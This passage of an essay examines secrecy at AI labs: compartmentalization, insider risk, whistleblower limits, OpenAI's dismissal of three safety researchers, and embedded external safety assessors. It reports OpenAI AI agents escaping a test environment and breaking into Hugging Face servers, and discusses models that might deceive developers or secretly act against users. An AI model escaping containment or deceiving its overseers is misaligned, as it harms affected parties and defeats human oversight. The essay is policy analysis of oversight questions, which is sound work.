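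Labs also face a constant risk that staff will take what they know to a competitor. People who leave a secret government program must keep its secrets for life, and few can openly work for a rival government, whereas AI researchers can move to a rival lab, and California generally does not enforce agreements that bar them from doing so. Nondisclosure agreements still apply, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not recognize which of their knowledge is secret. Much of a researcher's value comes from a sense of which approaches work and which fail, and this is hard to separate from a former employer's insights.

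Government and RAND's scheme handle need-to-know decisions in much the same way. In government, the person holding the information usually decides who needs to know it, and in RAND's scheme the compartment's owner does. Government employees can also formally challenge a classification. RAND's benchmarks include protections for employees who report security problems, but these are not the same as a right to challenge secrecy.

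Outside bodies, including the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) and congressional committees, oversee the government's handling of secrets. Labs have more freedom to choose who inspects them. For example, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's securities filing, says Anthropic plans to host embedded evaluators.

### Proposals for government-style secrecy

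Aschenbrenner wanted labs to become much more like secret government programs. In *Situational Awareness*, he claimed that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or compartmentalization. He predicted that, without better security, labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

He thought private companies could protect themselves from ordinary industrial espionage, but would need government help against a determined state. He proposed that researchers hold clearances, work in the kind of secure facilities used for SCI, and accept constant monitoring, strict compartmentalization and less freedom to leave their jobs. He expected labs to resist because any lab that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. But he argued that the US would be better off with 90 percent of its current pace of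 progress and its secrets intact than with a faster pace and no lead.

That comparison probably makes the choice too stark, because it assumes that nearly everything leaks without strict security and that strict security stops the leaks. RAND's lower security levels offer some protection at a modest cost, and even ISL5 might fail. Rivals can also find insights themselves. By mid-2026, when Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended, DeepSeek had built models that competed with leading American ones on several tests, which RAND attributes at least partly to algorithmic innovations. His prediction is therefore hard to judge from China's progress alone, since stolen insights and independent discoveries can produce similar models.

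His proposal also depends on how many people need each secret. He thought only a few dozen people at a lab needed the main implementation details of a breakthrough, even if more had to know the basic idea. Restricting those details could work well for Chen's recipe, whose value lies in an exact combination of techniques and settings, but less well for something like the attention mechanism, where the basic idea is itself the valuable secret.

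Aschenbrenner pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an employee could explain the most valuable ones to an outsider in an hour. Private companies can therefore protect secrets that are easy to pass on. However, many trading firms use noncompete agreements, which labs in California generally can't enforce.

Most later proposals offer an alternative to ordinary clearances. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the government's clearance process was too slow for AI companies and that the government's most extreme compartments would reduce productivity too much. She wanted a new form of vetting open to foreign researchers. At ISL5, RAND would require a clearance or an equivalent check for access to certain insights.

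*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also calls for vetting adapted to people who work with sensitive AI capabilities. It draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Three of its authors also worked on RAND's report, so its support for RAND's view is not fully independent. Participants did not rate vetting among the ten most important priorities, although partnerships between governments and labs came sixth.

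## Costs to coordination, trust, morale and internal criticism

The experts RAND consulted agreed that the strictest protections for algorithmic insights would be burdensome, but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it. A lab that expects a hostile state to steal its best ideas will accept delays that would seem excessive to a lab worried mainly about staff revealing them in careless messages.

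### Coordination

At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This limits what one disloyal employee can take, but research often advances when somebody combines two ideas. Suppose the ALPINE team has a training recipe and researchers in another top compartment have found a better model design. The recipe might work twice as well on the new design or fail completely, and nobody doing hands-on work in either compartment can find out. A lab with eight such compartments has 28 possible pairs. Only a few senior people could notice that a pair was worth trying, and they would become a bottleneck, as critics expected Conjecture's coordinator to be.

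Failed experiments are a problem too. Two teams can spend weeks on the same dead end because neither may tell the other about it.

The likely size of these losses is hard to estimate because RAND consulted mostly security specialists and Gross's wartime figures concern secrecy between companies.

To reduce these harms, a lab could reserve ISL5 for two or three insights, lift restrictions once rivals have found the same ideas, and merge two compartments when combining their work looks promising. It could also copy Los Alamos and allow open discussion inside one large compartment. All of these options except lifting outdated restrictions give an insider more to take. Merging compartments also requires someone senior to guess which teams should talk, and the 9/11 Commission criticized need-to-know for relying on this kind of guess.

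### Morale

Conjecture's 2022 policy warned that keeping secrets would take an emotional toll and that isolated people were more likely to leak. If so, looking after staff is partly a security measure. Letting people admit they were working on something secret probably helped.

MIRI seems to have been stricter on this point. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in a 2021 LessWrong post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, that many of her colleagues had secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. She recalled that researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

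Taylor also had a mental health crisis in 2017, and she thought the atmosphere around MIRI, including its secrecy, had contributed. Some commenters on her post who knew the organization disputed how much it was to blame and pointed to other influences in her life. One person's recollections four years later cannot settle that question. Her description of the rule against asking is more useful here because it shows how a measure meant to hide a few projects can discourage ordinary conversation among all colleagues.

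Secrecy of this kind is common at companies that guard unreleased products, and many people work under it without obvious harm. Secrecy toward outsiders may even be good for morale in a group that shares everything internally. MIRI's researchers, for example, reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they could talk to each other. But when colleagues have to keep secrets from each other, they lose the people they would normally talk to about a bad week or a failed experiment.

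Staff may also take exclusion personally. A researcher who learns that they were left off an access list that includes three teammates may feel distrusted, even though need-to-know is in principle unrelated to how far the organization trusts someone.

### Internal criticism

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against developing the most powerful systems in secret in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He assumes that a company may build AGI within a few years. He expects that, by default, the company will use the system internally while the public knows little about it, and will share the details with only a small group of its own people.

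That group would have to decide whether the AI was trustworthy, and the evidence would probably be ambiguous, since a system that behaves well in tests might still have goals its developers did not intend. The group would also be busy, under pressure from competitors and inclined to believe its own project was going well. If it misread the evidence, few other people would know enough to notice. Kokotajlo concluded that companies should share enough information for outside scientists to check their reasoning. He also objected that secrecy could let a few people use AGI to gain power over everyone else.

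Suppose a safety plan has a serious flaw, and each person who reads the plan has an independent 10 percent chance of spotting it. The chance that at least one reader spots the flaw would be 41 percent with five readers and 96 percent with 30. The table also assumes that each reader has a 5 percent chance of leaking the plan, and it adds a case in which the five insiders invite three skilled critics, each with a 40 percent chance of spotting the flaw.

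| Who reads the plan | Chance that someone spots the flaw | Chance that someone leaks the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Five insiders | 41% | 23% |
| 30 employees | 96% | 79% |
| Five insiders and three skilled critics | 87% | 34% |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumptions behind them. If the extra 25 employees know little about the subject and have only a 1 percent chance each, the group of 30 finds the flaw 54 percent of the time. Readers who share a manager, training and a deadline also tend to miss the same things, so treating their chances as independent is too optimistic. That overlap strengthens the case for critics from outside the team.

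The illustration also assumes that someone who spots a flaw reports it and that managers act. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Twenty House Democrats later wrote to OpenAI about the case. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), their letter cited a report that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If this account is accurate, the warning did not help even though it reached people who could act on it.

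The usual reply to Kokotajlo is that wider access also helps thieves and rivals, and makes the world less safe if a rival steals the method and builds AGI with less care. But Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require publishing everything. A critic who wants to know whether a model deceives its developers needs its test results and records of its behavior, but often doesn't need to know how to train it. Inviting a few chosen critics is therefore an attractive compromise, and the table suggests that it could work well. However, the lab usually chooses the critics, and the information that shows a model is dangerous is sometimes also a valuable secret.

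### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Both difficulties came up at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

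On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They maintained that they had stayed within the scope of their jobs and the company's norms. The central question in each case was about access.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. The letter's defense is that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies while he worked under them.

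Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behavior. According to Korbak and colleagues, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The ALPINE researcher in RAND's example does roughly the same when writing a summary for Dr. Chen. At ISL3, however, the compartment's owner approves each transfer, which goes through a logged channel, so it would be harder to dispute later what the sender had permission to share.

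Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that is what happened, OpenAI's systems failed at the most basic part of need-to-know, which is ending access when the need ends.

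OpenAI disputed the researchers' version. In a statement on October 9, it described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations. It did not specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

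OpenAI reportedly fired the three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI suspected that they had leaked model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), and it had recent reason to worry about insiders because police had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Constantin reports that the three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

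An employee might turn on disappearing messages out of caution, for the same reason that Conjecture advised its staff to talk rather than write, or to conceal a leak. An employer that finds the setting turned on can't tell which, because the messages that could show whether the employee leaked anything are gone. An innocent employee also loses the record that could clear them.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it cannot describe without revealing the information it wants to protect, and the researchers may be right that the company punished conduct it had tolerated a month before. Both could be true if the rules were unclear.

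The fired researchers were most worried about the staff who remained. They warned that the sudden and largely unexplained dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, and they asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with external safety organizations. The evidence for this chilling effect comes mainly from the three researchers themselves, who have the strongest reason to believe in it, and the company disputes their account. The effect is still plausible even if every dismissal was justified, because employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid all similar conversations, including ones the company wants them to have.

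In an October 29 letter, House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information.

### Limits of whistleblower protection

That promise would go beyond what the law requires. California law generally protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their own company, but not when they go to the press or private third parties, according to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, quoted in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Bullock knew of no law that covers disclosures to outside AI safety organizations.

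Two other laws have similar limits. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers able to investigate. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation. Neither law protects staff who message a nonprofit researcher on Signal, even if that researcher could judge the danger better than anyone in government.

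Bullock thought the law probably should not protect such disclosures. A good argument for this view is that a right to take secrets to any private group would let each employee decide alone who may have them, and a thief could claim to be worried about safety. But compartments also weaken the disclosure routes that the law does protect. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, and a researcher who sees only one compartment may have a suspicion but no way to check it.

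### Assessors inside the labs

Embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside a lab to check its safety, could ease this problem. They give staff someone independent to talk to and are a practical version of the chosen critics in Kokotajlo's debate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that these assessors should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. OpenAI soon agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access."

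Two AI companies negotiating with outside evaluators sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. Another person told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a lab considers crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

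Evidence of how AI speeds up AI development can be both risky to share and necessary for outside scrutiny. In November, METR published a report about Anthropic using AI to build models significantly faster. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report prompted concern about how close the top companies are to AI that builds more powerful models by itself. Detailed evidence of such a speed-up might help other developers achieve one too, and Conjecture would probably have called it an infohazard. But when a lab redacts this evidence, readers can't check it and have to rely on the assessor's judgment.

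On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce that in effect gives outside assessors access on a need-to-know basis. The announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), offers them resources such as source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is sensible for a narrow test, but it works less well when assessors are looking for problems nobody has thought of, because they can't say in advance which files will matter.

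The limits on conversation matter especially after the dismissals. According to NPR, if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. A worried employee therefore can't use the pilot to raise a concern with Apollo privately. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations really seemed able to talk to staff. She also criticized the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where assessors could have seen what employees were discussing.

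OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Mowshowitz criticized the restrictions but welcomed the pilot because it was voluntary and the partners were credible.

Transluce, for example, accepted limits on what it can publish in exchange for access to OpenAI's models. The nonprofit says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It may not publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. But an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive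 the complete report, and Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused. The committee can therefore check findings withheld from the public, although it belongs to the foundation's own board.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. It resembles the onion test, since readers learn that something is missing even if they don't learn what.

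EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale warned that such limited access might leave Apollo unable to determine definitively whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against their users.
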